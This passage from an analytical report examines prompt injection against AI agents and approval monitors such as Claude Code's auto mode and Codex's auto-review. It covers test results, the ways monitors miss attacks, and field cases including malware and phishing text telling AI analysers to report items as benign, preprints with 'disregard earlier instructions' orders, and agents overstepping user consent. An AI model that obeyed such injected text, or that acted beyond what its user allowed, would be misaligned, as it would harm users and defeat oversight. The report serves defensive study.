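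Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design for agents, in 2025. A planning model sees the user's request but never the output of any tool, and writes the steps as a small program. A quarantined model extracts information from outside text when the program needs it, but makes no decisions. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the interpreter checks each tool call against a policy based on data origin and context. An email assistant's policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a web page, however persuasive the page was.

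In the running example, the passwords will leave the company only when customers use the finished program, after the agent's run is over. CaMeL tracks data during the run and does not analyse what the submitted code will do later, so its protection does not extend to this leak. It could still mark the new line of code as derived from a web page, and a policy could then require a person to review it. But an agent that looks up documentation derives much of its code from web pages, so the policy might send nearly every change to a person.

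Debugging is also hard to plan in advance, because the right next step often depends on an error message that the planner is not allowed to read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the plans use a restricted form of Python in which features such as exception handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. A stricter language would allow stronger guarantees.

### Limits on what a verdict can do

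Fixed permission rules take some decisions away from the monitor. The company's software could reject any change that adds a network address missing from an approved list, whatever the monitor returns. The software would then block the password line even if the comment misled the monitor. But rules cover only the routes that people anticipated when writing them. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL*, an injected prompt could use an agent's permission to send email to leak sensitive data in a plausible message.

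Running the monitor on a different model gives weaker protection because plausible lies often transfer between models. Anthropic selected the 1,130 attacks in its test partly because they worked on several models. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% on Gray Swan's tracker suggests that the second model's quality matters as much as its difference from the first.

Failing closed helps only with refusals and malformed answers, such as those Cloudflare found. It would not stop the password line if the monitor mistakenly returned a valid "allow".

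An operator can send uncertain or irreversible cases to a person. OpenAI tested a related measure, a policy that tells an agent when to ask its user for approval. With the policy, the rate of harmful outcomes in simulated office work fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The agents faced ambiguous tasks rather than injections. The policy also relied on the agent to recognise when to ask, which a rule in ordinary software would not.

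The person also needs to see more than the monitor's summary, which may repeat the forged approval. In the example, the developer needs to see the line of code and the company's own record of approvals. An operator should keep such questions rare, because people gradually stop paying attention to frequent requests.

### Whether training can make injection rare enough

Some people expect better training to make injection an acceptable risk. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

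Their best evidence is the speed of improvement. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, working in a graphical interface without safeguards, had a breach rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt, which is equivalent to 11 of 14 scenarios. In July, Opus 5 failed in 1 of 14 scenarios with the same number of attempts. If the two tests were comparable, this is a very large improvement in five months. On the browser test, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5.

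The browser result of zero failures came from Opus 5 together with its probes and classifier. Opus 5 alone failed in 11 scenarios, so the headline gives the model too much credit. Mythos 5, another recent Anthropic model, failed in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards, so progress does not reach every model or setting. Because the probes and classifier are also products of machine learning, the result supports using several learned defences at different points rather than relying only on fixed limits.

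Others hold that only limits outside the model are dependable. David C bases this argument on how language models process text, and OpenAI has said that injection may never be fully solved. Further support comes from defenses, including StruQ and SecAlign, whose excellent test scores did not hold up against determined attackers. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a commissioned test of the automatic approvals in Claude Code found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, and that a researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts on a small sample.

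Some of the evidence on this side also comes from companies with something to sell. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the detector, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark has successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has had any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% success rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

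The larger gap in the case for outside limits is that most of its evidence shows trained defences failing, and much less shows that a monitor remains useful under those limits. For example, nobody has published a detection rate for a monitor built like CaMeL under adaptive attack.

Part of the disagreement is about how much risk an operator can accept, which depends on how many attacks its agents encounter. If a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, a company whose agents read 50 hostile pages a year would expect one successful attack in ten years, and a company whose agents read 50,000 would expect 100 a year. The first company might reasonably accept that risk if it could undo the harm, but the second could not. Both estimates assume that attackers do no better than they did in the benchmark, which is the assumption that adaptive attacks have most often proved wrong.

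A monitor exists largely to judge cases for which nobody could write a rule in advance. If a fixed rule could decide whether the developer wanted a new connection, her company would not need a model to review the change. But the critics are right that a low average rate guarantees nothing in a particular case, so the company can still use rules for the few actions that would be disastrous if the monitor were wrong, such as sending passwords to an unknown server. It can rely on the monitor where mistakes are reversible.

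## Tests of approval monitors in coding products

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, each include a monitor that can approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls its monitor auto mode, and OpenAI calls its monitor auto-review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan by November 2026.

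### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might try something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. Injected text may have redirected it. It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this in practice. Anthropic tuned auto mode to overeagerness and misjudgment because it had real examples of both, but it expects blocking the action to work whatever the cause.

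Auto mode intervenes at two points. After a tool runs, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans the output before the agent reads it. If the output looks like an injection, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for.

The other intervention comes before the agent acts:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own permission rules, but ignores any that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
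2. It allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project's folder without review, except for edits to certain protected files.
3. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. This is a language model that first answers only yes or no to blocking the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first answer is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.

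The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default rules, such as bans on disabling logs or deleting cloud storage in bulk. They also require it to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks, so hiding a dangerous command inside a script should not change the verdict.

Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes several changes since the launch in March 2026. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. In most sessions, a blocked agent now receives a fixed phrase rather than a written reason. An unattended run that reaches the limit on denials now continues without the blocked action instead of ending. If the classifier returns no valid verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

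### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. It doesn't receive the tools' outputs or the agent's prose. Anthropic gives the example of a file with instructions to send the project's secret settings to an outside address for "validation". The classifier doesn't receive this file, only the agent's attempt to send secrets to an address the user didn't mention, which it should block whatever the agent's reason.

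An injection therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and produce an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that hasn't read the injected text. Keeping that text from the classifier protects it from most direct persuasion, but an agent can still copy an outsider's words into a command. CLAUDE.md is another possible route in a shared project, because anyone who can edit that file can write text that the classifier will read. Operators should probably review changes to it as carefully as changes to the monitor's settings.

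The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got a name or value. For example, a deletion command may refer to its target by a variable whose value came from an earlier tool output. The classifier can then detect the deletion but can't identify the target. By default, it now blocks forced deletions of this kind until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it, which prevents some accidents but also delays legitimate work.

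Anthropic has gradually given the classifier some of the missing context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any unsaved work exists and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information on whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Ordinary software determines these facts, as it does with typed fields. Operators can also attach their own notes to a tool's result, and the classifier treats these notes as coming from the application. An operator who copied text from a web page into a note would undo much of the protection.

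The classifier treats limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as reasons to block an action. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A fixed rule is safer for any limit that matters.

### How Codex's auto-review differs

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex finds a safer method four times and stops to ask the user three times.

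The two monitors also read different material. OpenAI's Auto-review receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, according to its documentation. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. It can therefore often see where a value came from, but it may read hostile text in the process. Anthropic found that its own classifier did worse with this extra material, but tested this on overeager actions rather than injections, so the comparison doesn't show which design resists attack better.

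OpenAI's own tests used GPT-5.4 as the monitor. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the rate falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the monitor. They may well be right, but they don't report how many cases there were or how often the researchers agreed. They also acknowledge that human and automated testers misled auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

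### Anthropic's error rates from March 2026

Anthropic ran the first published tests of auto mode, using three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 attempts at exfiltration (sending private data to an outsider), which Anthropic generated.

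| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Exfiltration attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Let m₁ be the first stage's false-negative rate and c the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage then clears. The whole system's false-negative rate is

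m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)c.

For overeager actions, solving 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934c gives c of about 0.11, so the second stage cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first had caught. The same calculation gives 4% for exfiltration. But the second stage also removed about 95% of the false alarms. An operator protecting something especially valuable might prefer the first stage alone, if it could tolerate blocking one harmless action in twelve.

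The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, with about nine misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The 17% doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection, because in those sessions the agent went too far in trying to help and no attacker had written anything to mislead it. The 5.7% isn't an injection success rate either, although the exfiltration attempts are closer to what an attacker would want and many were disguised. A real attacker would first have to get the agent to make the attempt, which lowers the chance of success, but could also look for the kinds of attempt that the classifier misses most often, which raises it.

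### An outside test with ambiguous requests

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues in Hong Kong and Zurich published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. This evaluation, too, tested overreach rather than injection. They gave the agent 128 requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs, whose wording often left the exact targets unclear. The test environments contained similar items that the user had no right to touch.

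The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%). Of these, 51 were edits to files in the project's folder, so the classifier never reviewed them. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%).

Ji and colleagues say these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their environments also kept records of live jobs and stored files in the project's folder, which made unreviewed edits unusually dangerous. The 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. A language model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the labels.

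Still, the result fits Anthropic's own diagnosis that the classifier has trouble judging how far a user's consent extends. It also matters for prompt injection, because an attacker may find it easier to push an agent slightly beyond a legitimate request than to get an unrelated action approved.

### People and auto mode judging the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and human reviewers. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company, which ran the sessions. The testers worked on code in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

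The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is strong evidence that auto mode does better than people clicking through a long series of prompts.

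The table also shows that a tired reviewer would have added very little as a second check after auto mode. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A person who sees only a few difficult cases might do better. Anthropic reports that its users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though people may reject a plan just because they want something different.

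The testers' own code wasn't at risk in the study, so developers protecting their own systems may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each side would have blocked in the same sessions. The commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and the study included no attempts to persuade the classifier to allow them, so the 89%, like the 17%, doesn't measure resistance to injection.

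Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the study but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Also, a model graded the harm, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

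### Apollo Research's exercise

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. Most of the attacks were harmful actions, such as data leaks, rather than text meant to mislead the monitor.

Apollo gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

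The unseen attacks are the better guide to progress, because the combined 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the unseen set. If that set also started at 12%, the new rate would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%,

which suggests that most of the improvement carried over. Anthropic warns that neither figure describes ordinary use, since the attacks were meant to find the classifier's weaknesses.

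Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that the exercise took place but gives no figures of its own. It describes deciding what a monitor should read as one of the main problems for developers, because too little context leads to poor decisions and too much increases cost and the risk of injection. Anthropic's remedy illustrated the problem, since the classifier improved when it received more information. Apollo also sells a monitoring product and was inviting other developers to join similar tests, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to flatter auto mode.

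### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Only one of the tests that Anthropic published in August, the one by Trajectory Labs, used prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned this test too. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud.

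| Agent's model | Attack success without the monitor | Attack success with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is an impressive result for Claude Code, but auto mode can have contributed very little to it. Three models with 720 attempts each make 2,160 attempts, so if the 0.09% average in the column beside it covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks. Auto mode can have stopped at most those two, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. The test is good evidence that these Claude models rarely obey this set of injections, but it provides almost no evidence about how well auto mode would stop an agent that had obeyed one.

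The results for Codex are more informative about its monitor. With auto-review, successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 137 (19.03%) to 42 (5.83%), a drop of about 69%. The sandbox may account for some of that drop, because the unprotected version had neither the sandbox nor auto-review. The figures can't show that auto mode is the better monitor, because auto-review faced many more harmful actions from Sol than auto mode did from the Claude models.

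Trajectory Labs also fixed the attacks in advance, optimising them against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, rather than against the models in the table or their monitors. This arguably favoured Codex, since the attacks were developed on another company's model. The test covered the versions available in July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test excluded any protections in the two companies' browser extensions.

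### What zero successes can establish

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 720, the bound is 0.42%. An attack success rate higher than that would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

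But ten attempts at one scenario use the same task and the same hostile text. If the agent ignores that text because its wording is unconvincing, it will probably ignore it all ten times, so the last nine attempts add little information. In the extreme case, where the ten results always agree, the test contains only 72 independent results and the bound rises to 4.1%.

The truth probably lies somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is roughly

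n = 720 / (1 + 9ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, this gives about 131 attempts and a bound of 2.3%. Anthropic hasn't published the correlation, and no one can estimate it from a test with no successes.

The 4% bound is the safer choice because an operator usually wants to know whether the next hostile page will work, and that page is a new scenario rather than another attempt at an old one. Testing more models doesn't lower the bound much if they all face the same 72 scenarios. Ji and colleagues similarly grouped actions by prompt when they calculated their margins of error. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) grouped by task, because a single mistake can affect every test based on the same task.

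Even 4% is a bound only for scenarios like these 72. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

### Testing the monitor apart from the agent

Sharma and colleagues at two American universities and Microsoft Research tested monitors and other defences on actions that an agent might never choose. For the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated assistant benchmark, they generated tool calls that the tasks didn't need. Some were the calls that the benchmark's attackers want the agent to make. They counted an attack as admitted if the defence allowed every call the attack required.

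Auto mode admitted 74 of 581 attacks, or 12.7%. The table compares it with four research systems, all using Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions. The task figures come from separate runs without attacks.

| Defence | How it decides | Attacks admitted | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | A model judges each action | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
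| Permission Assistant | A model predicts the user's decision | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| AC4A | A model writes permissions once per task | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | A model writes permissions and updates them | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| CaMeL | Software tracks where data came from | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |

The 74 were not successful attacks, because the agent would still have had to obey the injected text. This is why auto mode could allow one attack in eight here, while no attack succeeded against the whole system in Trajectory Labs' test, where the Claude models rarely obeyed. Auto mode matters only after the agent has obeyed an injection, so an operator who relies on it as a second line of defence needs to know how often it allows an attacker's action.

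Auto mode also allowed more unnecessary actions overall than the other systems. Sharma and colleagues weighted each such action by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible action such as reading a file to 27 for an irreversible one that affects money or other people. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, compared with 8% to 11% for the four systems in the table. However, it refused at most 2.5% of a set of legitimate actions, while the other four refused between 5% and 32%.

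Progent let through a smaller share of the attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks, which suggests that stricter controls don't always make an agent less useful. But the tasks involved banking, travel, messaging and office work, whereas Anthropic wrote auto mode's rules mainly for coding. Sharma and colleagues also had to instruct the agent to propose each action, and they showed auto mode no earlier steps from the task. The 12.7% figure is the best outside estimate so far of how the classifier handles an attacker's actions, but it may not hold for a coding session.

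### Anthropic's position and Willison's reply

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays a security researcher's report of a successful attack. According to Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the report was based on five controlled runs, too few to estimate a general rate. Willison later agreed that the attack was not a classic prompt injection.

Anthropic is fairly cautious in writing. It says that auto mode lowers the risk for most users but can't eliminate it, because auto mode depends on classifiers, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, also recommended running auto mode in isolated environments. Some employees have made stronger claims in public. Willison quotes one who said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and another who thought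 the August article should have claimed to defeat the lethal trifecta, Willison's name for the conditions that make data theft possible.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. He is less convinced that it protects against prompt injection, which worries him more than accidents do, and he wants more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. Sharma and colleagues have since provided some outside evidence about the classifier, but nobody has published an independent test in which attackers revise their injections against the current version of auto mode. For now, Willison prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

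## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Tests of approval monitors use attacks that researchers wrote. Reports from live websites, inboxes and conferences describe attacks that other people have tried, but most contain far too little evidence to show that an attack worked.

### Three levels of evidence

A field report may show that somebody found text addressed to an AI reviewer, that a deployed reviewer read it, or that it changed the reviewer's verdict. Finding the text takes only a search. To show that a reviewer read it, an investigator needs the reviewer's logs or some trace of the text in its output. To show that it changed the verdict, the investigator must run the same reviewer on the same item without the text, and repeat the comparison if the verdicts vary from run to run.

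If the developer's security team finds the forged approval in a code comment, and the logs show that the monitor read the comment and returned "allow", the team still can't conclude that the comment fooled the monitor. The monitor might have allowed the change without it.

| Case | Found | Reached a working reviewer | Changed a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam page addressed to an AI advertising reviewer, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | No confirmed case |
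| Hidden instructions in preprints, 2025 | Yes, in 18 papers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unfinished malware addressed to AI analysers, 2025 | Yes | Only in the finders' own test | No, in that test |
| Phishing emails with hidden text, 2025–26 | Yes | Probably, in some cases | Unknown |
| Hidden text in résumés, 2019–25 | Yes, in about 1% | Yes, in hiring software | Unknown |
| Instructions planted by conference organisers, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Changed the wording of 795 reviews; effect on recommendations unknown |

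### A scam page addressed to an advertising reviewer

In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a web page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it, including a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. About three quarters of the pages with injections in Unit 42's data contained only one. This page's author repeated much the same message in many forms, presumably hoping that at least one would get through, and labelled the methods in the code.

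Unit 42 describes an attack designed to bypass an AI advertising reviewer and says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed one, although it calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertising review in its heading. Accounts that present the case as a successful bypass therefore overstate Unit 42's findings. Unit 42's description of the case also doesn't identify a platform whose reviewer read the page. Even proof that the advertisement had run would not show that the attack worked, since the platform might have had no AI reviewer, or one that would have approved the page anyway.

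### Searches of the public web

In April 2026 Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google first looked for well-known phrases from published attacks, but most of the matches were harmless, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. It therefore used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether the passage fitted the rest of the page, and people then checked the results.

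Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods researchers had published. None of the main categories concerned AI reviewers.

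Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest, which is plausible, but gives no counts. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would be 32%, and could easily be chance. The search also left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google has seen injections there and plans a separate study.

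Google reported that people had placed instructions for AI agents on web pages, but did not report that any agents had obeyed them. AI News (2026) covered the same research but claimed that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* is closer to the evidence. It notes that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling.

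In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) independently provide the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages belonging to only 285 hosts. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. More than half of these tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. Another 502 tried to force a favourable review, and 48 promoted a job candidate. The main targets were web scrapers, which many site owners want to keep out.

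Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages. The success rate was highest, at up to 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure. These rates don't carry over to monitors, which give verdicts rather than summaries, but they suggest that most injections now on the web are not very effective.

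The counts are more useful for estimating how often a detector's alarms will be right. About eight pages in a million contained an injection, far fewer than the 1 in 10,000 used in the earlier precision calculation. At the observed rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the same detector's alarms would be right. If 1% of items contained an injection, half of its alarms would be right.

### How the search method affects the result

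*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* found deliberately hidden text in roughly one per cent of 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that makes recruiting software. The researchers' software looked for text that a computer could extract from the file but a person could not see, rather than for suspicious phrases. A language model then judged whether the résumé's author had hidden the text on purpose.

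More than 90% of the injections they found in résumés contained no instruction. Applicants had instead hidden lists of skills or false claims of experience, often in text the same colour as the page. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections tried to replace the model's task with another. Job applicants and people who run websites want different things, but much of the difference probably comes from how each study searched for injections. Khodayari and colleagues started from phrases typical of known attacks, so they would seldom have found a false claim written in ordinary language.

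Existing detectors would have given a misleading count of the injections in the résumés too. In a sample of 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained injections, PromptArmor found seven and Prompt Guard five. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging more than 90% of all the résumés. An operator who runs one of these detectors over a monitor's past inputs and finds almost nothing therefore learns little about whether those inputs contained attacks that consist of false claims.

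The résumés came from working hiring systems, so the hidden text did reach the software it was meant for, though that software was not always a language model. From 2019 to 2023, when applicants who hid text were mostly trying to fool keyword searches, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in the longer-running dataset contained it. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers learn about the trick. Some may instead have moved their invented skills into visible text, which this method would not detect.

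### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported instructions to AI reviewers in 17 arXiv preprints, papers posted online before formal peer review. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also searched arXiv and found 18 such preprints. The same searches on four other preprint sites found none.

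Twelve of the 18 papers contained a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions, the sort of text that barely changed GPT-5's scores in Zhou and colleagues' laboratory tests. Seven used identical wording, and Lin suspects that authors copied the text from one another. Lin found the papers by searching for known phrases, so the search could have missed instructions with original wording. Lin also points out that authors can add an instruction to the copy they submit to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly, so the 18 may include only papers whose authors forgot to remove it.

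Some authors said their instructions were a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin is unconvinced, because all of the instructions asked for a favourable review, and a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

Nobody has shown that any of the 18 instructions changed a real review. *Nature* noted that it was unclear how often AI reviewers act on such text, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. The closest evidence comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. According to its *Publication Ethics* page, the organisers found hidden instructions in a handful of the papers they had accepted in 2025. They called the practice scientific misconduct but did not withdraw the papers, because the conference was about a week away. The acceptances don't show that the instructions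 worked, since the papers may have been good and ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with AI.

### Conference organisers plant their own instructions

The following year ICML's organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers. For each submitted paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling an AI model to include both phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A reviewer would hardly ever use both by chance, and people checked every match.

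ICML's organisers found the planted phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, written by people who had agreed not to use AI. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. ICML then rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule.

This is the strongest field evidence that injected text can reach a model in real use and change what it writes. The organisers could establish this because they had planted the text themselves, knew what a success would look like and could examine every review. Researchers studying attacks by strangers have none of these advantages. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, far more often than in the experiment with web pages. Perhaps the rate was higher because a request to use a certain phrase fits the task of writing a review better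 than an order to abandon the task.

The 795 reviews don't show that hidden text can change a verdict. The hidden instruction was to include a phrase, and a model that follows it might still refuse to raise a score. The reviews also don't give a success rate in real use, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI. Some of those who did will have noticed the instruction or rewritten the model's text, and Agarwal and colleagues believe they caught mainly the most careless.

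A company whose monitor writes explanations could use the same method by planting a harmless request for an unusual phrase in some of the material the monitor reviews, then searching the explanations for that phrase. It would need to keep a record of what it had planted. Any match would show that the monitor follows instructions in text it should only judge. A lack of matches would not show whether false claims can mislead the monitor.

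NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to catch peer reviews written by AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had hidden the instructions. He changed his mind when he found hidden instructions in a second paper. A monitor that treats every hidden instruction as evidence against the author would make the same mistake, and might make it with any file that someone else can edit.

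### Malware, phishing emails and code

In June 2025 an anonymous user uploaded a malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the program that told any AI model analysing it to report no malware. Check Point tried the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. The program seemed unfinished, and Check Point could only guess at the author's motives. The attack's failure on two 2025 models is weak evidence about today's analysers, but the sample shows that at least one malware author had thought of the attack by then. The misleading comments that Cloudflare found in proxy scripts the following year had a similar target.

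Reports of phishing emails describe several attempts to mislead automated filters:

- In August 2025 a fake notice about an expiring Gmail password contained hidden text meant to confuse AI analysis, according to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*.
- A fake Booking.com invoice, sent that September, hid instructions to classify the email as benign. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* attributes the discovery to the security company StrongestLayer.
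- Other phishers hid harmless passages about sportswear or a love story, apparently to make the email as a whole look innocent. A source told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" such cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work."

Sublime Security, which sells email protection, says the injections it sees most often try to confuse systems that analyse email. It regards attacks on AI agents that manage people's mailboxes as mostly demonstrations so far. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the injections Sublime has been seeing in the wild try to get a verdict of harmless from security tools.

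This is almost the reverse of the web, where few injections target reviewers. The difference makes sense because a phishing email usually has to pass a filter before anyone reads it, whereas a web page can attract visitors without anyone's approval. Operators should therefore expect more attacks on a monitor when an attacker needs its approval to get something valuable. Sublime has a commercial interest in the threat and reports a proportion rather than a count, but the pattern is consistent with attackers' incentives.

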